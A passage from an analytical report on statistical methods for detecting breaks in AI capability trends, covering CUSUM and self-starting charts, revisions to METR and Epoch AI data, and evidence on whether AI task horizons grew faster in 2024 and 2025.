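Gandy and Kvaløy also applied the method to regression models, using a CUSUM of the distances between each observation and its predicted value, and got similar results. But in their simulation the explanatory variables took the same range of values before and after monitoring began. A trend line has to extrapolate, because every new release is later than the whole baseline, so the wider limits needed to allow for estimation error delay detection much more. In the eight-release example, a slope one standard error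 too low takes S to 33 after 20 new releases. To avoid a false alarm from that error for five years, an analyst needs a threshold of at least 33. Even if the baseline is accurate, the near-doubling of the ECI's growth rate in the earlier example would take eight releases to detect with that threshold, instead of three.

### Self-starting charts

In 1987 Hawkins proposed a CUSUM that needs no separate baseline period. It compares each observation with the average and standard deviation of all the observations before it:

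W = (x − average of the previous n − 1) / (standard deviation of the previous n − 1)

The analyst then multiplies W by √((n − 1)/n), finds the result's cumulative probability under Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, and converts that probability to a standard normal value. The multiplication accounts for error in the estimated average, and the t distribution accounts for error in the estimated noise level. If the data are independent and normal with a constant average, the converted values are independent and exactly standard normal, so the published run lengths apply. The method needs only three observations to start.

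The same idea works for a trend. The analyst refits the line before every release and divides the new release's distance from it, in estimated standard deviations, by the square root of the bracket in the prediction-error formula. The t-distribution lookup uses n − 3 degrees of freedom, where n includes the new release, because the line is fitted to n − 1 releases and has two parameters. After eight evenly spaced releases, a ninth that lies three estimated standard deviations above the line is equivalent to only 1.9 standard deviations under a normal distribution.

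Statisticians disagree about how much self-starting charts solve this problem. Matthew Keefe and colleagues argued in 2015 that two users of such a chart will still have different average run lengths because their first few observations differ. Lombard and Hawkins reply that the method requires fresh starting data after every alarm, so each user's run lengths average out to the nominal value. They add that Keefe's objection would apply equally to the ordinary t-test, whose error rate changes if one group's average is held fixed.

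Their reply is correct for a factory, where the process keeps running and new starting data are easy to collect. An AI index has one history, and its users may see only one or two alarms in a decade, so errors in the baseline don't average out. Many people also base their charts on the same early models, and if those models' scores were unrepresentative by chance, all the charts will raise a false alarm at about the same time. Even so, a self-starting chart has the right probability of a false alarm before anyone sees the data, unlike a chart with a plug-in baseline.

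### Updating the baseline

A self-starting chart updates its baseline after every release, and users of ordinary charts can do the same. This works very well when nothing changes. Huberts and colleagues started with five samples and added 1,995 more during monitoring. The resulting charts had an average ARL of 346, almost the same as charts that had 2,000 samples from the start.

The baseline can absorb a real change. In another simulation, Huberts and colleagues gave each sample a 1% chance of starting a half-sigma shift, which then lasted until the chart raised an alarm. The average ARL was 344 if the user could find out when each shift began and remove the affected samples, but only 189 otherwise, because the shifted samples distorted the estimates.

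When the trend line is updated with releases from after a break, it bends towards the new slope. If the break follows eight baseline releases, the expected distance from the refitted line, in standard deviations, peaks at 1.9 times the slope change at the seventh release after the break, then shrinks. With a fixed and accurate baseline, the distance would be seven times the slope change by then and still growing. The near-doubling of growth therefore takes five releases to detect instead of three, even if the analyst knows the noise level. On the expected path, a speed-up of a third takes about five years to detect instead of 18 months, and a somewhat smaller one might never reach the threshold.

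Does and colleagues describe a compromise by Giovanna Capizzi and Guido Masarotto, who delay adding new observations to the baseline so that an alarm has time to sound first. With four releases a year and a slow acceleration, the delay would have to be a year or more. An AI analyst also can't do what the better-informed user in Huberts and colleagues' study did, because there is no machine to inspect to confirm when the change began.

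Rank-based charts avoid estimating a baseline. Lombard and Hawkins recommend CUSUMs that use only each observation's rank among those seen so far. In a rising series almost every release ranks first, so an analyst would have to rank the gains per unit of time instead, and these are very noisy when releases come close together.

### Simulating the whole procedure

The most general remedy is to simulate the analyst's whole procedure, as for a retrospective test. For monitoring, the simulation also has to include errors from shared tasks, fit the baseline to the same number of points as the real one, and run the chart for as long as the analyst plans to monitor.

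With the eight-release baseline, holding the chance of a false alarm within the next eight releases to 5% requires a threshold of at least 13.5, even if errors are independent and the noise level is known. At that threshold, the near-doubling of growth would take about five releases to detect, the same as with the self-starting chart.

Martin and colleagues used this kind of simulation to set their thresholds. The thresholds hardly changed when they varied the baseline from 30 to 60 to 100 days, so they used 30 days. This result probably does not carry over to AI trends, because they simulated data without a trend and their test compares old and new data afresh each day instead of extrapolating a fitted line.

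A simulated threshold depends on the assumptions behind the simulation. If an analyst assumes independent errors but neighbouring models share errors, the threshold will be too low. It is better to simulate under several plausible assumptions about correlation and noise, and to use the highest resulting threshold.

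## When past data points are revised

A monitoring threshold suits only the data used to set it, and evaluators keep revising those data. In January 2026, METR's estimate of how fast time horizons had grown since 2023 rose by about a quarter after METR changed its tasks and remeasured some old models. It had not added any new models.

### Data vintages

Economists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Statistical offices publish a first estimate of national output within weeks and then revise it for years. A data vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date. In *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, Dean Croushore and Tom Stark (2001) collected vintages of the main US series, one per quarter from the mid-1960s onwards, so that researchers could test a forecasting method on the numbers a forecaster would have had at the time.

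In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), Athanasios Orphanides studied the Taylor rule, which recommends an interest rate based on inflation and the output gap, the difference between actual output and its estimated trend. He calculated the rule's recommendations for 1987 to 1992 from the data available to the Federal Reserve at the time and again from revised data, and the two sets differed considerably. Judging the Federal Reserve by the revised data therefore means judging it on information it did not have.

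The output gap in economics, like the distance that a CUSUM adds up, is measured from an estimated trend line, so new data can move the line as well as the point. A revised AI series may therefore show a break that nobody could have detected at the time, or no longer show one that had justified an alarm.

### METR's larger task suite

METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and edited 53 of the others, generally because a task was confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. It also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

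METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software that gives a model its tools, and some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. It lists old and new 50% horizons for seven models:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
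| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +0.1 |

The revision lowered the estimates for the two oldest models and raised them for the five recent ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

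The old and new trends rest on somewhat different sets of models, as METR cautions, but this explains little of the change between them. A straight line through the seven models in the table has a doubling time of 174 days with the old values and 138 with the new ones, the same proportional change as between METR's trends. About three quarters of the change in slope comes from the two GPT-4 versions, because they lie furthest from the middle of the record. The estimate of how fast AI improved up to late 2025 therefore changed mainly because METR revised its values for two models from 2023.

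METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on its new tasks. For the trend since 2019, it joined their old values to the new ones. The doubling time of this combined series stayed at 196 days, but its shape changed. GPT-3.5 kept its horizon of about 0.6 minutes, which Epoch AI lists among METR's older figures, while the first GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. The increase between them shrank from ninefold to sixfold, and growth after GPT-4 became faster. The change in growth looks like an acceleration, and METR found that a straight line fitted the combined series slightly less well. Part of this apparent acceleration would disappear if the three oldest models' horizons had also fallen on the new tasks.

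The new doubling time since 2023 is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only weak reassurance, because the interval allows for an entirely different set of tasks, whereas 102 of the original 170 carried over unchanged. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would mean the new series measures a slightly different quantity.

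### The curve-fitting fix of March 2026

METR made another revision on 3 March 2026, this time without changing any tasks. METR found that the code that fits each model's S-curve, with horizon h and slope β, had not been choosing the most likely curve. It had been maximising

10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

The second term is a regularisation penalty, which discourages large values of a parameter. Here it made every curve slightly too shallow. The effect on h depends on where the model's data lie, as rearranging the S-curve shows. If a model succeeds with probability p on tasks of length t, then

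h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If a strong model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, its horizon is 8 hours with a slope of 1 and 9.3 hours with a slope of 0.9, because a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. If a weak model completes 20% of 16-minute tasks, its horizon is 4 minutes with a slope of 1 and 3.4 minutes with a slope of 0.9. The penalty therefore made horizons too short for the weak early models and too long for the strong recent ones, which exaggerated growth.

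The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings, and had less effect on early models. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon had fallen by the full 20% and the first GPT-4's had stayed the same, a doubling time of 131 days between them would have risen to about 137. That change is much smaller than the January revision and in the opposite direction.

More downward revisions seem likely. METR tried other reasonable curve fits, and most of them reduced recent horizons, by up to 35%. The fit that best predicted unseen groups of tasks gives every model the same slope. Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths might cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR calls this very uncertain. Leaving out publicly available tasks cuts that model's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of these changes stay inside the error bars, and METR considers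 the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty. But economists regard predictable revisions as a sign that the first estimate ignored available information. Someone monitoring for a speed-up should therefore be slower to raise an alarm if the expected correction is downward.

### Every update re-estimates the ECI

Horizons change when METR decides to revise them. The ECI changes with almost every update, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together. According to its *FAQ*, a model's score may shift slightly even if its own data have not changed. A new result on a benchmark changes the estimate of that benchmark's difficulty, and with it the capability estimate of every model tested on that benchmark.

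The index's inputs change too. It began with nearly 40 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, used to score 264 models. METR's time horizons are one of the 59, so a revision by METR can also change the ECI. Another is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version's lower tiers and 40% in its hardest tier. It rescaled the scores to allow for these errors, and it uses the corrected second version wherever a model has scores on both.

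The scale of Epoch AI's index has also changed. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the upper anchor as GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, but the December 2025 edition uses GPT-5 at high effort. Changing the anchor multiplies all distances between scores by the same factor. This changes the points gained per year but not the ratio of the slopes before and after a break, so it is a problem only if an analyst mixes scores from different editions.

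Two editions, one with data to December 2025 and one that Epoch accessed on 1 September 2026, give these scores:

| Model | Release | December 2025 edition | September 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | 127.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 142.7 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148.8 | 147.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 153.1 |
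| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | not listed | 155.1 |

Most changes are around a point or less. Epoch AI ran a similar check when it extended the index back to 2021, and found that the models' ranking hardly changed. But a small change can alter which models count as frontier. GPT-5.2 was below the record in the first edition but is above Gemini 3 Pro in the second. When Epoch later added GPT-5.2 Pro, the record for December 2025 rose by about a point.

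Gemini 1.5 Pro is a more serious case. The first edition has one entry for it, dated May 2024, which Epoch AI later split into a May version scoring 127.2 and a September version scoring 132.7. The first edition had apparently given the May entry the September version's score, which created a false record only weeks after Epoch's estimated break in April 2024. With the error corrected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 in June, takes Gemini's place on the frontier. Repeating Epoch's hinge fit with this one change moves the break to about early May and raises the Bayes factor from 5.7 to about 11. For someone who started at 4 to 1 odds against a break, this raises the probability of a break from 59% to almost 75%. This correction strengthened the evidence for a break, but one of the same size could as easily have weakened it.

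Mixing scores from different editions is the easiest mistake to make. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported scores of 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 161 for Claude Fable 5. By September their scores had risen to 161.7 and 162.5. An analyst might fit a baseline to scores recorded as they were announced, then take new scores from a later edition that runs 1.5 points higher throughout. That shift equals one standard deviation of the noise in the earlier CUSUM example, so a chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would raise a false alarm after about ten releases.

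Epoch AI's switch to a Bayesian method in late 2026 changed the estimator as well as the scores. Epoch used to require at least four benchmark scores for each model. Its *Methodology* now requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, so a model can drop out of the index because most of its scores are too close to zero or one. Epoch still uses the old method for scores in single fields such as mathematics, and its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using those scores to study long-term trends.

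### Revisions in the compute database

Epoch AI's database of training compute is harder to check for revisions. Its *Changelog* has three entries, from June 2024 to July 2025, all about documentation, definitions or presentation. For example, Epoch redefined its confidence field in terms of 90% intervals in 2024 and clarified which models count as frontier models in 2025. The log doesn't record changes to individual models' estimates or the dates when Epoch added models. To tell whether a bend in the compute trend came from a new training run or a revised estimate, users have to compare saved copies of the database.

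Many estimates depend on others, so revising one can change several. Epoch AI derived its figure for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, by multiplying its estimate for Grok 3 by a factor between 1.1 and 1.8 and taking the geometric mean. If Epoch halved its estimate for Grok 3, the figure for Grok 4 would halve too, and a frontier series could lose two of its highest recent points. Estimates that Epoch inferred from benchmark scores, such as the one for Claude 3 Opus, can change whenever the benchmark data do.

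### Four causes of an apparent break

A detector may find a break because evaluators introduced new tasks, because they changed the estimator, because they added models late, or because AI progress really changed pace. An analyst with archived vintages can start by running the same detector, with the same settings, on each one, cutting all of them at the same release date. If an older vintage shows no break at that cut-off and a newer one does, a revision caused the difference, since the newer vintage contains no later releases. Finding out which kind of revision takes more comparisons:

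| Cause | What to compare | What the analyst finds if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Late-added models | The new vintage with and without the models that the old one lacked | The break disappears without them |
| Changed estimator | Both estimators on the same raw results | Only one estimator gives a break |
| New tasks | Old and new tasks, with the same models, software and estimator | Only the new tasks give a break |
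| Real change | Every version, extended with new releases | All versions give a break, and the evidence grows as models come out |

The first comparison requires only saved scores. The second requires the raw results, and the third requires running old models on the new tasks, which is impossible once a developer has withdrawn those models.

In January 2026 METR changed its tasks and its software together, so comparing the two published versions cannot separate the effects. METR also ran some models on all four combinations of tasks and software. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software, Vivaria, and 78 minutes with the new software, Inspect. On the new tasks, it had 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. Switching to Inspect therefore lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones, which suggests that random variation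 between runs is part of the difference. The new tasks raised the horizon with either software, and METR concluded that the software caused a relatively small share of the changes.

A model added late can reveal a real change that the first vintage missed, as GPT-5.2 Pro might have done if it had been further above the record. New tasks can also measure a different skill from the old ones. If models have improved faster at long projects than at short exercises, a suite with more long projects will show faster growth, and both growth estimates will be correct for their own tasks. Rerunning the analysis cannot settle which suite better represents AI progress.

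### Working with vintages

Tracking revisions first requires saving dated copies of the data. A useful copy contains the scores with their intervals, each model's release date, the date its score first appeared, the raw results and the version of the code. METR keeps data for both versions of its horizons in a public repository. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Epoch has published the code for the ECI. It also offers the exact data behind its September 2026 analysis for download. But its list of benchmarks always reflects the current fit, so outsiders who want earlier lists have to save them.

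With an archive, analysts can judge past alarms on the data available at the time, but most tests of AI trends do not do this. To compare growth curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early part of a record and scored its predictions of later models. The earliest cut was June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for time horizons. Neither series existed then, so Epoch must have cut a later dataset by date, which economists call a pseudo-real-time test. The early scores in such a dataset are more accurate than any a forecaster could have had at the time, because later models had helped to establish how hard the benchmarks were. The ranking of the curves may still be right, but the measured forecast errors are probably too small.

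An analyst should also measure detection delay from the day METR published a score, since nobody could have acted on it earlier. A later revision that removes a break does not show that the alarm rule was bad. The rule is bad only if it raises alarms too often on the data vintages available when it was run.

Whenever evaluators change a measure, they should run both versions on the same set of models, spanning the whole record. If METR had rerun only the five most recent models in its table, it would have found increases of 7 to 55%, which look like a rise in level. Only the GPT-4 results show that the slope changed. Multiplying the old values by a constant, the simplest way to join two versions, can correct a change of level but not a change of slope.

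Finally, evaluators can report the typical size of revisions alongside the sampling error. For the seven METR models, the root-mean-square revision was 0.6 doublings and the sampling error was about 0.5. For 11 frontier models since 2023 that appear in both editions of the ECI, excluding Gemini 1.5 Pro and the anchors, the revisions were about 0.6 points and the sampling error about 2. Sampling error alone is a reasonable guide to the uncertainty in an ECI score, but it misses much of the uncertainty in a time horizon.

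METR's revisions moved the estimates for old and new models in opposite directions, so analysts cannot treat the revisions as independent noise. Reporting the slope under each version is more informative. Since 2023 the horizon has grown by 2.2 doublings a year in the old version (95% interval 1.7 to 2.8) and by 2.8 in the new one. If a monitoring rule raises an alarm on only one version, it has detected a difference between task suites, and the analyst should wait for more releases before calling it a break.

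## Did growth in AI task horizons speed up in 2024 and 2025?

The claim that AI agents began to improve faster in 2024 predates most of the data now used to support it. Kwa and colleagues published METR's first time horizon estimates in March 2025. They reported that time horizons had doubled every 212 days since 2019 and that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". They had data on 13 models, and the evidence for a speed-up came mainly from two of them, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were above the long-run trend line. They found this gap hard to distinguish from noise, although it remained when they changed their method, for example by giving partial credit instead of a pass or a fail.

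METR had already seen faster growth in exploratory work but had not trusted it. On the longer tasks alone, the horizon doubled about every six months across nine models from 2023 and 2024, but about every three months across only the 2024 models. Because one small dataset gave such different answers, METR judged that no extrapolation would be robust. It therefore wrote 66 very short tasks, which let it measure models back to GPT-2, from 2019. The longer tasks, with models from 2023 to early 2025, then gave a doubling time of 191 days. METR took this as support for a single trend, since it was close to the 212 days for 2019 to early 2025.

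That check could not have detected a change in 2024, because its window began in 2023 and averaged a slow year with a fast one. By METR's original values, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 211 days, almost exactly the long-run pace. In March 2025, someone could reasonably have interpreted the record as a lull followed by some catching up.

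Later models made that view hard to hold. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling every 115 days. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, before the March fix lowered recent values. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with 12 hours, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, the previous leader. The newest figure comes from Kinniment and colleagues' November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days.

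### Why a line fitted from 2024 is not a test

Task horizons have a fitted doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019. This difference does not establish that the growth rate more than doubled, because fitting two lines with different slopes does not test for a break.

Analysts chose 2024 as the starting point after seeing that the recent points looked steep, so they were searching for a break date without using the higher threshold that a search requires. Short windows also give very uncertain slopes. If six models come out two months apart and each horizon has noise of half a doubling, the slope has a standard error of 0.7 doublings a year. An unchanged trend of 1.7 doublings a year could easily produce a measured slope from 0.3 to 3.1, or a doubling time from more than three years down to four months. The 104 days that Kwa and colleagues give for 2024 models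 is just beyond the fast end of that range, and the range assumes that nobody picked the window for its steepness.

The separate line also does not have to meet the earlier record. In January 2026, METR listed revised horizons for five recent models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. A line with an 89-day doubling time through the middle of these points gives a horizon of about 2 minutes at the start of 2024. But GPT-4 had already reached 3.5 minutes in March 2023, so the line implies that horizons fell during 2023. Forcing the line to start from the 3.6 minutes of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 lengthens the doubling time to about 102 days. Part of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from fitting a downward level shift that did not happen.

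### Tests that include a break

A hinge regression avoids that problem because its two pieces have to meet. One analyst, posting on an internet forum, fitted a straight line and a hinge to the logarithms of METR's horizons, using frontier models only. The hinge had the lower (better) BIC, and its faster trend began in February or March 2024. The analyst then repeated the comparison a few thousand times, each time deleting a random 20% of the points, and the hinge still did clearly better.

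Another user suspected that the break date would vary by several months and asked for its distribution. The percentiles were:

| Percentile of the estimated break dates | Decimal year | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 | start of January 2023 |
| 25th | 2024.14 | late February 2024 |
| 50th (median) | 2024.31 | late April 2024 |
| 75th | 2024.35 | early May 2024 |
| 95th | 2024.36 | mid-May 2024 |

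Half of the dates fall within a span of less than three months, but the rest include a long tail of earlier dates. Epoch AI's interval for its capability index is lopsided in the same way.

Deleting points can show whether the result depends on one or two models, but not how often a search would find a hinge in a series whose trend never changed. A chance pattern in the full record will usually remain in a subset with four fifths of the points, so a hinge selected in most subsets may still be noise. To measure the false-alarm rate, the analyst would have to simulate series with no break and run the same search on them.

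The spread of dates is also too narrow to serve as a confidence interval, because the subsets overlap so much. For a well-behaved statistic and independent points, the spread across subsets that each omit a fifth of the data is about half the true standard error. Break dates are not well behaved, so doubling the spread is only a rough correction. The spread also leaves out errors in the measured horizons, because every subset uses the same horizon for each model.

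Epoch AI also looked for a break in METR's series and put it in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. The forum result gives a different date, and METR's fit since 2024 shows a larger speedup. Growing 40% faster would shorten a 212-day doubling time to 151 days, whereas METR's fit gives 89 days.

The forum analyst also tried splitting the models by type instead of by date. This version included models that had not set records, and it fitted one line to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and another to all other models. The two lines seemed to fit well, and the analyst took this as good evidence that reasoning had caused the change. But nearly all the reasoning models came out after nearly all the others, so splitting by type is almost the same as splitting by date. Any other cause that took effect in late 2024 would have produced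 similar results.

The analyst had already noticed a problem with attributing the speed-up to reasoning models. The first one, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, about half a year after the estimated break, and several earlier non-reasoning models were already on the faster trend. One reply suggested that developers had begun using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds, before they released models that reason at length. That would fit with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, being unusually good at software engineering for its time. A better test would compare reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same months.

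### Why the dates disagree

If either fitted line is too high or too low, the estimated break date shifts by the error divided by the change in slope. An error of half a doubling shifts the date by three and a half months if the growth rate has doubled, and by almost nine months if it has risen by only 40%. Estimates of April and October 2024 are therefore compatible, especially if the speed-up was as modest as Epoch's figure suggests.

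METR's revisions cause errors of this size. The doubling times below come from METR's old and new values for four of its models:

| Period | Length | Doubling time, old values | Doubling time, new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, to GPT-4, November 2023 | 8 months | 362 days | almost no growth |
| GPT-4, November 2023, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 16 months | 175 days | 117 days |
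| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 9 months | 115 days | 113 days |

Measurements of the same agents on two versions of the same suite suggest different kinds of change, although none of the growth rates is precise. By the old values, growth sped up from one period to the next, which fits a gradual acceleration. By the new values, growth went from almost nothing to a steady pace at the end of 2023, which fits a sharp break. If each horizon could be off by a factor of two, the doubling time in the last period could be anywhere from about 70 to about 280 days, though the range is somewhat narrower if the models share some of their errors.

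It is easier to show that growth changed than to say when. In the earlier example, an evaluator measures six models a year with noise of half a doubling. If the doubling time fell from 212 days to 110, the t statistic two years after the break would be 5.9, above the threshold of 3.1. A 40% speed-up would give only 2.6. With noise of one full doubling, even the larger change would fall just short, at 3.0. That much noise is conceivable, since the January revision moved the two GPT-4 versions by 0.6 and 1.2 doublings. The evidence for some speed-up is therefore good, provided that the recent pace is close to twice the old one.

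### Four curves that fit equally well

Jonas Moss's Bayesian analysis is often cited as a reason to doubt the acceleration. Moss fitted a single model to METR's raw results, with an ability for each AI agent and a difficulty for each task. Average difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but individual tasks can be much harder or easier than their length suggests. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI agents as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

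Moss then let ability follow one of four curves over time: a straight line (steady exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law, or a curve that levels off. He scored each on how well it predicted results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, and the average squared error of the predicted success probabilities was 0.067 for all four. In the forecasts, however, the levelling curve almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three all eventually did.

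The comparison shows that data from 2023 to the end of 2025 are not enough to tell whether growth is still accelerating, holding steady or starting to slow. It does not rule out a change in 2024, because none of the four curves contains a break. Moss left out a hinge because the data in the main analysis did not go back far enough to need one.

METR researchers objected that the series goes back to 2019, and that over the full range they would expect a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit best. Moss refitted all four curves to the combined record and found even smaller differences, of about three points. But adding the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible kink that a single smooth curve did not fit well. This is some evidence for a break rather than a smooth acceleration, although Moss did not test a hinge on the combined record either, because the fits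 take a long time to run.

### Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes

A horizon series can also bend because the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data as a curve, f, that could rise at varying rates but never fall.

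The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. An agent that can do three-minute tasks can therefore do many thirty-minute ones, and going from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To compare the curve with the line, Nguyen and Fithian fitted both to four fifths of the 79 groups of related tasks and predicted results on the rest. The curve did better on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

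Most of the models in that range date from 2023 and 2024, so the flat stretch may have produced the apparent speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian do not discuss this possibility. They say they do not challenge the exponential growth in the data, and the following inference is not theirs.

In their model, an agent has a 50% chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, so its horizon h satisfies

f(log h) = ability

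If ability improves steadily, log h rises steadily wherever f is a straight line, but it rises faster wherever f is flatter. Suppose that difficulty rises only a fifth as fast between 2 and 30 minutes as it does elsewhere (an invented figure), and that outside this range the horizon doubles every 212 days. Going from 2 to 30 minutes would then take five and a half months instead of two years and three months, and the horizon would end up almost nine times as long as the old trend predicted. An analyst who tested for a break soon afterwards would find a large one. With a few more years of data, the analyst would see that it was a level shift, because growth returns to its old pace above 30 minutes.

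This would happen to Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons. But METR's published horizons come from a straight-line fit, which does not contain the flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability and compared them with METR's horizons, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 on the logarithmic scale. METR's series therefore behaves more like a measure of ability than of human time, and if ability had improved steadily, METR's line would have stayed almost straight through the flat zone. The typical mismatch is 6% of the spread in log horizons, or about a sixth of a doubling for models spread evenly between 3.5 minutes and 16 hours. That is much smaller than the 3.2 extra doublings produced by two years of doubling every 110 days instead of every 212.

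The flat stretch is therefore a poor explanation for the bend in METR's chart. If anything, the near-identity suggests that ability itself began to grow faster, at least on this statistical model's scale.

A cruder check leaves out the flat zone and compares growth below 2 minutes with growth above 30 minutes. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, says GPT-2's horizon could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3 seconds. Growth from there to GPT-3.5's 0.6 minutes, about three years later, was 1.2 to 2 doublings a year. Growth from o1, at about 40 minutes in December 2024, to Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours in February 2026, was 3.6 doublings a year, so the speed-up remains. Kwa argues that GPT-2's exact horizon doesn't matter because it hardly affects the long-run slope. That is fair, but it considerably affects the size of the change in slope.

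### Errors at the long end of the scale

Errors in the human times can also create a false bend in a series, but only if they affect just part of the scale of task lengths. If METR had overstated every task length by the same factor, the whole line would move up without changing slope. If the error grew steadily with the logarithm of the length, every doubling time would change in the same proportion, and recent growth would still be faster than earlier growth by the same ratio.

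When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with estimated human completion times, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They found that annotators had underestimated how long the easiest problems take. This made the horizons of weak models too short, so growth looked faster than it was.

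ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the human times in METR's own suite by including the uncertainty from failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that no person had completed. The horizons changed considerably (counting failed human attempts, for example, raised them by 28 to 47%), but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Without more data from METR, ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had worked on the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks look shorter than they are and recent growth is faster than METR reports.

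The robustness check concerns the overall doubling time, whereas the claim of a speed-up depends on the difference between two periods. That difference is most vulnerable to errors in the lengths of long tasks, since most of the recent models' horizons depend on task lengths that METR estimated without timing anyone. If the horizon had doubled every 212 days from o1's 40 minutes, it would have reached 2.7 hours, instead of 12, by Claude Opus 4.6 14 months later. For length errors to produce the whole speed-up, METR would therefore have had to overstate the lengths of long tasks by a factor of about 4.5 relative to those of 40-minute tasks. The correction for length errors that METR considered possible is far smaller, at 25 to 40%.

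Sampling error is a greater concern. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Even with a true horizon of 5 hours, the doubling time since o1 would be 147 days. But if o1's true horizon was also 80 minutes instead of 40, the doubling time becomes 224 days and the speed-up disappears. This would require the o1 estimate to be too low and the Opus 4.6 estimate too high, which is unlikely but not absurd given how noisy both are. In April, Lee thought it was unclear whether the acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

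### The measurement ceiling

METR's larger suite of January 2026 briefly narrowed the intervals for the strongest models. According to METR, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, but Claude Opus 4.6, released days later, had an upper bound 5.5 times its estimate. In the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper edge of the suite's range, at roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with that suite.

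In a trend-break test, a result of "at least 16 hours" is a censored observation, meaning that only a lower limit is known. Entering it as exactly 16 hours soon produces a false slowdown. If horizons really went from 12 hours to 24 and then 48, the chart would show 12, 16, 16. Dropping such models also biases the slope downwards, because it removes the ones that improved most. The correct treatment is to include the probability that the horizon exceeds 16 hours in the likelihood, which keeps the information that the model was strong without assigning it an exact value.

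METR's June 2026 horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was scored, so an analyst can also move the newest point by choosing a scoring rule. That point affects the slope more than most. With eight models evenly spaced over two years, raising the last one's horizon by one doubling increases the fitted slope by about 0.3 doublings a year. A fair test would report the result under each scoring rule.

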